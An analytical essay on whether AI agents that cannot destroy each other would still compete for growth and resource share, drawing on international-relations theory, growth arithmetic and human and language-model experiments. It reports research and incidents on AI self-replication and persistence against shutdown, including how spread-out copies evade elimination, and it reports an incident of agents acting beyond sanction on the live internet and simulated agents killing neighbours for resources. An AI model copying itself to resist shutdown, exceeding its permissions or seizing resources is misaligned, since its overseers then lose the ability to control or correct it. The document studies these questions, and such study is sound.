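# Competition over growth and resource share between AI systems that cannot destroy each other

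## AI rivals that cannot destroy each other

Advanced AI agents, systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, might become rivals. If no agent can eliminate another, they could still compete to grow faster and hold a larger share of resources. At first, those resources would be compute (processors and time on them) and the energy to run it. Later, they might be the light and matter of the solar system and other stars.

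The assumption that rivals cannot destroy each other matters because fear of destruction is the most familiar reason to watch a rival's strength. A state with a hostile neighbour counts the neighbour's tanks. If the tanks could do it no harm, it might stop counting, or it might start to worry about the neighbour's factories instead. Similarly, if AI agents cannot eliminate each other by attack, their rivalry might end, or it might shift to growth and resource share. Nobody has observed two such agents, so evidence about real companies and states applies only by analogy. The arguments come from international relations, the economics of growth and the study of space settlement.

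### What could make an agent hard to destroy

A present-day AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone with enough storage can copy the file. An attacker who wrecks one machine running the model achieves little if a machine elsewhere holds the same file. Copying would therefore be the main way an agent becomes invulnerable, meaning that no rival can eliminate it.

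How well copies protect an AI system depends on whether they fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all fifty of a system's copies is then 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one percent. But fifty copies on the same operating system, with the same security flaw, are closer to one copy, since an attacker who finds the flaw can reach all of them. Spreading copies across different countries, owners and kinds of machine therefore matters more than adding copies, because it leaves them with fewer weaknesses in common.

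Backups help less. A copy on a disk in a vault is hard to find because it draws no power and gives off no signal. But an agent whose last copy is in storage has survived only in a limited sense, because it can't act or control any resources until somebody starts it again.

Hiding hardware or placing it far away can also protect it. An attacker cannot strike hardware it cannot locate, and a target in another part of the solar system takes time and energy to reach. Some writers expect defence to have the advantage in space for such reasons, but this claim is disputed and concerns technology that does not exist yet.

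### Survival, secure holdings and open access

The word "invulnerable" can refer to three different conditions, and an agent can meet some without meeting the others. An agent survives if no rival can eliminate it. It has secure holdings if no rival can gain more than it loses by seizing or ruining the resources the agent already controls. It has open access if it can expand into unclaimed resources without a rival blocking it.

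A recent proposal from the AI company Anthropic gives an example of survival without secure holdings or open access. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe a small AI model that spreads by itself across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They argue that it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Even if it persisted for years, its holdings would not be secure, because the devices' owners could unplug them or throw them away. Its access would not be open either, because it could grow only by breaking into more devices, and manufacturers could fix the vulnerabilities it uses. To survive, it would also have to spread faster than defenders removed it. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and defenders who cleaned up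 more than half of the infected devices in each doubling period would shrink the population.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) models how technologically mature civilisations would settle the universe, and assumes that resources are secure once claimed. Sandberg's reason is that a civilisation able to convert matter into energy could make a scorched-earth threat to burn off its holdings before an invader took them. The invader would have spent resources on the invasion and gained none, so an invader who wants resources has no reason to invade.

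Sandberg allows an exception for invaders with goals other than resources, and the exception may be larger than it looks. Suppose two agents have 100 units each. One uses up 10 units on an attack, and the other burns 50 of its own rather than give them up. The attacker has fewer units than before, but its share of the total has risen from half to 64 percent (90 of the remaining 140). A scorched-earth threat deters an agent that wants resources to use, but it is much less clear that it deters one that wants to be ahead of its rival.

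Each secure claim also leaves less for other agents to expand into. An asteroid that nobody can take from its owner is closed to everyone else. If all holdings were perfectly secure, the order of claiming would be very important, because no one could later correct the outcome by force.

### Growing richer while losing share

An agent's resource share is its resources divided by the resources of all agents together. Its growth rate is the percentage by which its resources increase in a year. An absolute gain is how much the agent gains regardless of its rivals, and a relative gain is how much it gains compared with them. Unclaimed material does not count toward the total until somebody claims it. A rival can therefore lower an agent's share by claiming unowned material, even if the agent's own holdings are secure.

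The table below compares two hypothetical agents that start as equals. Agent A grows by 5 percent a year and agent B by 10 percent.

| Year | Agent A's resources | Agent B's resources | Agent A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 163 | 259 | 39% |
| 20 | 265 | 673 | 28% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 11,739 | 9% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 1,378,061 | 0.9% |

Agent A grows every year. After a century it is more than 130 times as rich as when it started, and B has taken nothing from it, but A's share of total resources has fallen from a half to less than one percent.

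A smaller agent loses share to its rival only if it grows more slowly. The research organisation Forethought illustrates this with countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size as long as both grow at the same exponential rate, even though the gap in dollars keeps widening. A poorer agent that matches its rival's growth rate therefore falls further behind in absolute terms but keeps its share.

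An agent is marginalized when its share of resources has shrunk so far that it survives but has almost no influence over what happens. No single percentage marks this point. An agent with 9 percent may matter a good deal if ten others of similar size need partners, but may hardly matter if one rival holds the other 91 percent.

### How far the AI systems of 2026 are from this

Today's AI systems do not come close to meeting the assumption. The leading models run in data centres, on hardware that companies own and can switch off. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows both the control that operators have and where it can lapse. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge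 had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This is reassuring about operators' ability to shut systems down, but they cannot intervene until they notice a problem.

An off switch of this kind works as long as the agent stays on the operator's machines, so several groups measure whether models could copy themselves elsewhere. AISI uses *RepliBench*, a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families that Black and colleagues published in 2025. It splits self-replication into component skills: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. The five models in the original study succeeded at many of these skills but posed no credible threat of replicating.

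AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. But the tasks are simplified, and models attempt them one at a time. In the real world, a model would have to complete the whole sequence undetected, and AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to manage this. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

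Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on new hardware and keep access to it. This pattern matters more here than the average score because keeping access is the skill closest to invulnerability.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (May 2026) reported that openly downloadable models set up working copies of themselves on other machines in a test network. They did so in up to a third of the runs in which the model did not refuse. The target machines were easy to attack because each had a deliberate flaw and no defences. Still, the models completed the whole sequence of steps, whereas RepliBench had tested the steps separately.

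In a study from October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examined whether a model could do without powerful hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got itself running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Larger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match that by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

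That estimate is an extrapolation by a company that sells AI models. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, the simplified tests left out some security barriers, and the experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more sympathetic. She thought the scenario was reasonable to consider and that its likelihood was not yet known, but was neither zero nor 100%.

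Even if the more worrying reading is correct, a model spread across television boxes would have solved part of the problem of survival but almost none of the problem of growth. The boxes would be slow, and their owners would keep replacing them. Anthropic raises the possibility that the model might later break into data centres, but it would then be running on guarded machines whose operators have strong reason to remove it. Evidence about self-replication is relevant to the first of the conditions above, but it has very little bearing on whether an AI agent could hold resources securely or expand without hindrance.

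### Does safety end the rivalry?

One can argue that safety removes the reason to compete. On this view, a rival's strength is dangerous because the rival may use it to attack, but an invulnerable agent with secure holdings cannot lose anything to an attack. It can therefore ignore how fast others grow and focus on its own absolute gains, which trade and shared technology would usually increase. The political scientist Robert Powell argued similarly that relative gains matter to states when others can turn those gains into force.

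An AI system that cannot lose anything to an attack can ignore how fast others grow only if fear is the sole reason its share of resources matters. A system that wants a particular unclaimed star, or a deciding voice in a joint decision, has a reason to care about its rivals' growth even if no rival could ever hurt it.

On the opposing view, safety only changes the form of competition. Sandberg's model illustrates this by assuming that conquest is impossible and showing that a race still follows. Two groups start from the same place and try to claim as much of the universe as they can. The group with more resources sends probes to every destination its rival has chosen and uses its surplus to make them faster. If each side can see what the other is doing, the richer group arrives first everywhere, so the poorer group keeps any territory it already has but gains no more.

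Forethought reaches a related conclusion about countries in an essay it calls speculative and tentative. A country that leads in AI might produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. This would give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Other countries might catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover, but the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was ahead.

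Neither work shows that agents unable to destroy each other would want to compete. Sandberg assumes that both groups are trying to claim as much as possible and asks what happens next. Forethought asks whether a country could outgrow the others, and thinks that doing so would probably take a deliberate and well-coordinated effort. Both works support the claim that if agents want a larger share, being unable to attack each other will not stop them from competing for it.

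The two sides of the disagreement would judge agent A's position in year 100 of the table differently. If safety removes the reason to compete, A has done very well, because it is rich and secure and B's wealth doesn't matter to it. If safety only changes the form of competition, A has lost, though it may not have known it was competing, and B will decide nearly everything that happens outside A's borders. If A had foreseen this in year 10, when it still held 39 percent, it might also have questioned the assumption that an attack was hopeless.

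## Why an agent safe from destruction might still care about its share

For much of the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether a state would sign a deal that made it richer but enriched its partner more. They disagreed largely about how much of a state's interest in its partner's gains comes from fear of attack. Their debate therefore gives some idea of how much rivalry would remain between AI agents that could not destroy each other.

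### The dispute over relative gains

Both sides accepted that states live under anarchy, which in this field means that no higher authority can make them keep their promises. Liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. They often used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a blog post, gives a version in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 points if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat. Players who expect to keep meeting can deter cheating by threatening to cheat in later rounds, and liberals thought international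 institutions could help states do this.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied on behalf of realism, the school that treats conflict as the normal condition of international politics. He argued that liberals had overlooked another obstacle to cooperation: a state may refuse an agreement because its partner would gain more, even if it trusts the partner to keep it. He quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" In Waltz's example, two states divide a gain two to one, and the state with the larger share uses it to damage or destroy the other.

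Grieco argued that all states watch the gap between themselves and others because they fear what others could do from a stronger position. He called them "defensive positionalists". He was answering the scholar Oran Young, who had read realists as claiming that states want the highest possible rank, and he accepted that some states may want this. If he is right that fear is the motive, an agent with nothing to fear should lose most of its interest in the gap.

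Liberals had already given relative gains a smaller role. According to Grieco, Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only where states pursue positional goods such as status, which one state can have only if others have less. Charles Lipson expected states to be sensitive to relative gains only in security relationships. Security concerns would mostly disappear between agents that were sure of their safety, but competition for status would not, because status doesn't depend on anyone's ability to attack.

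Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found a gap in Grieco's rule even for states that fear each other. The rule compares a state's gain with its partner's but leaves out what would happen without the deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. A state will also turn down a deal that favours it over its partner if the deal leaves it worse off than before. An agent that cares about its share should therefore compare the share it would have after the deal with the share it would have if it refused, both of which can differ considerably from its share today.

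### How the threat of force makes relative gains matter

Grieco and his opponents mostly attributed their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead kept states' goals fixed and changed the constraints they face. The blog post compares this approach to that of economists, who expect a monopolist to behave differently from a firm with many competitors but assume that both want profit. In Powell's model, the constraint that matters is whether a state can profitably use force, which depends on the cost of fighting.

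A game with invented numbers, simpler than Powell's, shows how this works. Agents A and B start with 100 units each, and each wants only to finish with as many units as possible. First, A accepts or refuses a deal that would give A 10 units and B 40. Then B decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least 1.25 times the defender's resources. A successful attacker takes everything the defender has but loses a fixed number of units in the war.

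If A refuses the deal, the two remain equal, no attack can succeed, and each keeps 100 units. If A accepts, it has 110 and B has 140, about 1.27 times as much. B can then win a war, and whether it wants one depends on how much it would lose by fighting.

| | A refuses | A accepts, war costs 60 | A accepts, war costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B does next | Cannot win | Attacks | Stays at peace |
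| A's final resources | 100 | 0 | 110 |
| B's final resources | 100 | 190 | 140 |

A works backwards from B's choice. When war costs 60, B would gain more by attacking (110 units) than it would lose, so A refuses the deal. When war costs 150, B has no reason to attack, and A accepts. A's decision changes where the cost of war equals 110, the value of what B could take. A's goal is the same in every column. It refuses the deal in order to protect its own 100 units, though somebody who saw only the refusal might conclude that A resents B's success.

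B would like to promise not to attack, but A couldn't enforce that promise once B is stronger. B could solve the problem by giving A part of its gain. In this game a transfer of 2 units is enough, since it leaves B with 138 and A with 112, just short of the ratio B needs to win. Agents who fear force can therefore still cooperate, but that fear limits how unequal the terms can be.

Powell returned to the point in a review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994). Grieco had written a concern for relative gains into each state's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the state wants them. Powell objected that this may suit a particular model but not all models. A term for relative gains can stand in for a danger that the model leaves out, but it becomes misleading once that danger changes. An agent that cares about a rival's gains for their own sake will still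 care after it becomes invulnerable, while an agent that cares only because it could be attacked should stop once it can't be.

Taken alone, Powell's result implies that invulnerability should weaken rivalry over share, but this requires an agent's holdings to be secure as well as its survival. Suppose that B cannot eliminate A but can seize 40 of A's 110 units by spending 20 of its own. A would survive with 70 units, fewer than it would have had without the deal, so it would refuse again. A stops worrying about B's gains only when B cannot profit by taking anything from it.

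Agents that can't eliminate each other should also find it easier to punish cheating. According to the blog post, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is a different game, because there may be no next round. If neither agent can be eliminated, there is always a later round in which to punish a cheater. But the threat may be weak. If an agent's share has fallen below one percent, a cheating partner might hardly notice its refusal to trade.

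### What happens with more than two rivals

The games so far have only two players, so any fall in one agent's share is a rise in the other's. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that this effect is much weaker when there are more than two. He also found that the concern matters much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

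The number of agents could affect whether an agent that cares about its share accepts a deal. Suppose that A and B have 100 units each, and a deal would give A 10 more and B 14 more. If they are the only two agents, A's share falls from 50 to 49.1 percent. If there is a third agent, C, which also has 100 units and takes no part in the deal, A's share rises from 33.3 to 34 percent, because A and B both gain on C. With ten agents that start out equal, A's share rises from 10 to 10.7 percent. An agent that cared only about its share would therefore refuse the deal if there were two agents and accept it if there were three.

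Refusing the deal can also shrink A's share, which falls to 30.9 percent if B then makes the same offer to C. Competition for share then gives A a reason to cooperate, because the agents that trade with each other outgrow the one that stays out.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered this fairly directly, with an additional proof that the effect of relative-gains concerns still shrinks as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. Grieco preferred Powell's model but complained that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's reply discussed the uses of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. This second objection matters more for invulnerable agents, because if concern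 about relative gains has other sources, it may persist even without the danger of attack.

In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) challenged Snidal on different grounds. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states usually rises because an existing state breaks up. Under these assumptions, concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows.

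The share arithmetic supports his point about break-ups. If B splits into two agents with 50 units each, there are three agents but still only 200 units. A deal that gives A 10 and one of the halves 14 leaves A with 49.1 percent, the same as if B had not split. A third agent helped A in the earlier example because it added 100 units to the total. The size of the other agents matters for the same reason. If A and B have 100 units each and eight small agents have 1 unit each, the deal lowers A's share from 48.1 to 47.4 percent, even though there are ten agents.

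The number of running AI systems would therefore be a poor measure of how strong the rivalry is. A million copies that share the same goals and pool what they earn are a single competitor. Two very large agents surrounded by thousands of small ones would be close to the two-player case, in which Snidal agrees that relative gains obstruct cooperation.

### Reasons that remain without force

A case in Grieco's notes suggests that states can worry about a partner's gains without much fear of war. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues used Norway and Sweden as an example of a security community, a group of states confident that they will not fight each other. Yet Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation in the 1950s and for much of the 1960s. It changed its mind as it became less worried about getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden. Sweden also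 offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industrial projects. This is weak evidence that Norway cared about Sweden's gains, because a government can want better terms for its own industries without caring how its neighbour does. But it does show that dividing gains can be hard even without the danger of war.

An agent might care about the division simply because the total is finite. The blog post takes this argument from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. When two states divide a dollar, any extra cent for one is a cent less for the other, so every gain from the division is relative. The post treats later benefits, such as goodwill after a border agreement, as separate from the division. Similarly, if A and B are dividing the last 1,000 asteroids within reach, A may want B to claim fewer even if A has no interest in B's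 rank.

This reason depends on how much A wants and on what the agents can do with what they divide. If A needs fifty asteroids and there are a thousand, B's claims don't matter to A until very few are left. The agents may also be able to make each asteroid more productive, even if the number of asteroids is fixed. Suppose A would get 500 asteroids without a deal, and B offers technology that makes each one 20 percent more productive if A accepts 480. A's output rises from 500 units to 576, although its share has fallen. A finite total makes territory a matter of relative gains, but agents that use territory to produce something else may still gain a good deal by cooperating.

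A richer rival can also price an agent out of scarce goods before everything has an owner. In the earlier growth example, A grows 5 percent a year and B grows 10 percent, so B soon becomes far richer. If both want the same especially good site for a power station or a launch facility, B can outbid A. What A can buy with its wealth therefore depends on how much its rivals have, at least for goods that nobody can make more of. For goods that agents can produce in any quantity, such as ordinary processors, a rich rival may help A by paying for larger factories that make them more cheaply.

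Standards and shared infrastructure give larger agents another kind of influence. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to bargain over which agreement to adopt, even when choosing a telecommunications standard, which cooperation theorists had treated as one of the easier problems because everyone gains from using the same one. Suppose compatibility is worth one point for each percent of the world's resources that an agent can trade with, including its own. An agent with 90 percent loses 10 points if it insists on its own standard and nobody follows, while an agent with 10 percent loses 90 points if it stays out. The smaller agent will probably give way without any threat of force.

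Fearon also argues that repeated interaction can make agreements harder to reach. The longer states expect to deal with each other, the easier it is for them to enforce an agreement, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. This reasoning seems to apply with more force to agents that expect to survive for thousands or millions of years, which could be unusually good at keeping agreements but unusually slow to reach them.

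Leverage of this kind works only on agents that need something from others. Lieshout describes this trade-off for states, which produce more by specialising and trading but also become exposed to their partners' decisions. An agent that makes its own energy and processors and has open access to new material could ignore a rival's standard. It would lose some of the benefits of trade, but a cautious agent might accept that loss. Agents therefore have a strong reason to value share as leverage if they share an economy, but only a weak one if each could manage alone.

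An agent that is safe now may still fear attack to some degree if it is unsure about the future. Waltz thought that uncertainty about others' future intentions was enough to work against cooperation, even if neither side currently meant any harm. Uncertainty about technology has the same effect. In the game where A could accept 10 units while B gained 40, suppose that A is safe today but might later lose its protection, in which case B will attack and take everything. Accepting the deal gives A 110 units if the protection holds and nothing if it fails, while refusing keeps the two agents equal and leaves A with 100. A should refuse if it thinks the chance of failure is above about 9 percent, and it has more reason to refuse if B's growth could make failure more likely. An agent would have to be quite sure of staying safe for a long time to ignore relative gains altogether.

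An agent could also want to be ahead for its own sake. Grieco cites Joanne Gowa's suggestion that a state may value both its own payoff and the difference between its payoff and another state's. He did not think this described all states, but an agent with this preference would still have it if it were safe from destruction. Whether AI systems would have such a preference is an empirical question, and experiments on rank-seeking are more direct evidence than theories about states. An AI system trained mainly to beat opponents might plausibly acquire the preference. A system trained to complete tasks for users would have a less obvious reason to acquire it, although it might still want resources for the reasons above. If some agents seek growth, they may come to hold most of the resources even if they are rare at first.

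### How the shape of an agent's goals matters

How hard an agent competes for share depends on how much it values having more when it already has a lot. Suppose an agent can either take 10 percent of all resources for certain or accept a gamble with equal chances of getting 30 percent and 1 percent. If its utility is linear, each additional percentage point is worth the same to it, so it values the gamble at the average, 15.5 percent, and prefers it to the certain 10 percent.

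An agent with logarithmic utility values each doubling of its share equally, so going from 1 to 2 percent is worth as much to it as going from 15 to 30. It would refuse to trade a certain 10 percent for an even chance of 30 percent or 1 percent, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, while the logarithms of 30 and 1 are 3.40 and 0, which average 1.70. It would prefer any certain share above about 5.5 percent to this gamble. An agent that needed only 5 percent for a project and had no use for more would also refuse, since it could lose the resources it needs and would gain nothing from a larger share.

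Two agents with logarithmic utility could therefore settle on a division that two agents with linear utility would gamble to improve. Lieshout uses diminishing utility similarly to explain why states do not put all their effort into acquiring the means of security. He adds that states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. If AI agents behaved the same way, one that saw its falling share as a loss might gamble where the logarithmic formula predicts caution.

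Diminishing marginal utility makes an agent more cautious, but it does not make the agent indifferent to its rivals. Whether the agent is indifferent depends on whether it values the amount of resources it holds or its share of the total. In the gamble, the two are equivalent if the total is fixed. In the growth example, the logarithm of A's resources rises by 4.9 over the century, while the logarithm of its share falls by about 4.0.

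We can write an agent's preference about the rival itself as the agent's own gain minus k times the rival's gain, where k measures how much the rival's success bothers it. If a deal gives A 10 units and B 14, its value to A is 10 minus 14k. If k is 0, A cares only about itself and accepts. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 and A still accepts. If k is above about 0.71, the value is negative and A refuses 10 units to keep B from getting 14.

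Grieco's own formula multiplies k by the gap between the two gains, so the same deal is worth 10 minus 4k and A refuses only if k is above 2.5. Lieshout criticised the formula for this, using an example in which a state would gain 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, Grieco's formula gives the deal a value of 0.5, so the state accepts, although Grieco's written argument implies that it should refuse because its partner gains more. If the same k applies to the partner's whole gain, the value is minus 17 and the state refuses, so a figure for k means little without its formula.

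Lieshout's replacement is a weighted average of a state's own gain and the difference between the two gains (its own gain minus its partner's). Leaving aside his adjustments for time and probability, this equals the state's own gain minus k times its partner's gain, where k is the weight on the difference. He expected k to be high between neighbours of similar strength and low between states that are far apart or very unequal. He reasoned that a much stronger state has little to fear from a weak partner's growth, and that the weak state is reluctant to get into conflict with the stronger one.

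That reasoning is about threat, and its conclusion can reverse when the threat is gone. Suppose an agent with one rival cares only about its share. A deal raises its share if its percentage gain is larger than the rival's. This is equivalent to using the formula with k equal to the agent's resources divided by the rival's. If A and B have equal resources, k is 1, so A refuses the deal that gives it 10 units and B 14. If A has less than about 71 units for every 100 of B's, it accepts, because 10 units are then a larger percentage gain for A than 14 are for B.

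For the agent in the lead, k is above 1 and rises as the lead grows. In year 50 of the growth example, B has about ten times A's resources. If B cares only about its share, it will turn down a deal worth 10 units to itself and 1 unit to A, even though A cannot harm it.

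## What experiments show about competing for relative position

Experimenters can test whether people and language models will give up a gain to hold a rival back when no participant can attack another. People often do, although many seem to want equality rather than a lead. The motive is harder to identify in AI agents, because in most experiments they are either told what to want or given other reasons to compete.

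### People who can only outscore each other

In what social psychologists call a maximizing difference game, a player can gain only a better position relative to the other player by competing. *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II* (Minas, Scodel and colleagues, 1960) used an early version known as H4. Each cell of the table gives your points first and the other player's second.

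| | Other player cooperates | Other player competes |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| You compete | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Competing lowers a player's own score by one point and the other player's by three, whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about their own score should always cooperate. But at least one player competed in 72 percent of plays, according to *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that revisits the experiment. If the players chose independently, each competed about 47 percent of the time.

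Some of these players may have misunderstood the table. The essay notes that laboratories at the time did not routinely check that participants understood the payoffs. Others may have competed because they didn't want to fall behind. The essay models such a player by subtracting a penalty from its score for each point it is behind. If the player minds being a point behind as much as it values a point of its own, competing becomes the better choice once it expects more than half of the others to compete. Players who have no wish to be ahead can therefore all end up with zero points.

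In *The Sharing Game*, Kennelly and Fantino (2007) removed this worry about the other player's move by making the other player passive. Participants made 20 choices between two options, such as 7 points for themselves and 9 for the other player, or 5 for themselves and 3 for the other. Half of the participants received seven cents a point, and the other half received points with no cash value. The table shows three simple strategies, what each earned in the paid version, and how many of the 200 participants in the first experiment followed it.

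| Strategy | Own earnings | Other's earnings | Own share | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the larger amount | $10.08 | $13.44 | 43% | 24 |
| Equalize the totals | $8.40 | $8.40 | 50% | 35 |
| Always compete | $6.72 | $3.36 | 67% | 22 |

About one participant in nine gave up a third of the available earnings to finish as far ahead as possible. Most of the others mixed their choices. Overall, participants picked the competitive option about half the time, close to the estimate for H4, but many did so to keep the totals roughly level. A single competitive choice is therefore weak evidence that someone wants to be ahead.

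In every choice, the participant could deny the other player three points by giving up one, the same ratio as in H4. If we value an outcome as one's own gain minus k times the rival's, as in the earlier discussion of preferences, competing is the better choice when k is above one third. Participants who always competed behaved as if their k was at least that high.

Paying participants real money made them much less likely to compete every time. Of the 100 who were paid, 3 always competed, compared with 19 of the 100 whose points had no cash value. The wording also seemed to matter. When Kennelly and Fantino ran a second experiment that avoided the words "game" and "player", the cluster of people who always competed disappeared. This comparison is weaker than the one for money because the two experiments used different groups of participants, but 46 participants in the first had volunteered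 that the words influenced them to compete.

It made no detectable difference whether participants thought the other player was a person or a computer. In the first experiment, 50 participants played for money against a computer, and 15 of them finished ahead and said they had wanted more points than the computer. They can't have feared what it would do with its winnings, so this is fairly good evidence that some people value being ahead for its own sake, at least when it costs them only a few dollars.

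Competition is less common when people can choose an equal split directly. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, participants divided points and penalties between members of their own group and another group. They chose equality 71 to 75 percent of the time and competition 8 to 9 percent. *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* reports a similar pattern among 28 people, who took an unequal split in their own favour 60 percent of the time when it also earned them the most, but 18 percent of the time when it put them ahead without earning them the most.

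Organisations may be more competitive than experiments on individuals suggest. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, groups reported caring more than individuals about earning more than the other side. When both sides had equal power, the average ratings were 4.41 for groups and 3.45 for individuals. The side with more power also gave ratings 0.2 to about 0.5 points higher than the weaker side, as expected from the earlier share arithmetic for an agent in the lead. But groups also distrusted the other side more, so wanting to win may not fully explain their competitiveness.

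### Language models with an assigned taste for rank

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how much a person cares about other people's payoffs. In the standard test, the person makes six choices, each from nine ways of dividing resources with someone else. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) explains how to convert the answers into an angle, arctan((G − 50)/(K − 50)), where G is the average amount given to the other person and K is the average amount kept. Someone who keeps 80 and gives 40 on average scores about −18 degrees. Scores below −12.04 degrees count as competitive, and scores from −12.04 to 22.45 degrees count as individualist, meaning the person cares mainly about their own payoff.

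The test could help researchers find out whether a language model has a competitive preference of its own, but much of the work has instead given models an orientation and observed their behavior. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used the test to measure how closely models matched four target orientations. The competitive target was to maximize the difference between one's own benefit and that of others.

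*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) tested such an assignment in a longer game. The models played Port of Mars, in which residents of a Martian habitat pursue their own points while maintaining a shared settlement. Residents can trade resources but have no armies. Each model received an explanation of SVO and an angle to represent. Models with low angles rejected more trades than models with high ones, and they asked for more resources than they offered far more often.

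This fits the idea that concern for relative gains makes agreements harder to reach, but the experimenters told the models how much to care about the other players. We can't tell whether a model would refuse the same trades without that instruction. The result does suggest that a developer could use a prompt to make an agent compete for rank, at least to some extent.

Competitive agents might also end up in charge of others. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource they can exhaust. The researchers again assigned the preferences. They gave the voters neutral personas and gave the leadership candidates orientations that ran from altruist to competitive, with the most competitive at minus 45 degrees. On the usual interpretation, an agent at that angle values a point lost by the others as much as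 a point gained for itself, which corresponds to k = 1.

### When agents can kill for resources

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents with no assigned goal on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food. Moving costs 2 units of energy and staying still costs 1, a food source provides 50, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no statement that survival is desirable.

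The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. In their harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 percent of trials, even though this could shorten its life.

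Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but their averages and standard deviations match six per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of them. When they added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in one of six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. With the same sentence added, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Calling the task a game seems to have made people more competitive, so the wording may push people and some models in opposite directions, though killing a neighbour is very different from denying somebody points.

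Scarcity probably matters too. In longer runs with food available and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked only occasionally. With no food and little energy, they never shared and usually attacked. The two sets of runs differed in several other ways, including the number of agents, so scarcity may not fully explain the change in behavior.

An agent with 20 units of energy can stay still for about 20 steps, and killing a neighbour with the same amount roughly doubles that. An agent that cares only about its own energy therefore has a reason to attack, so none of these attacks shows that a model wanted to be ahead.

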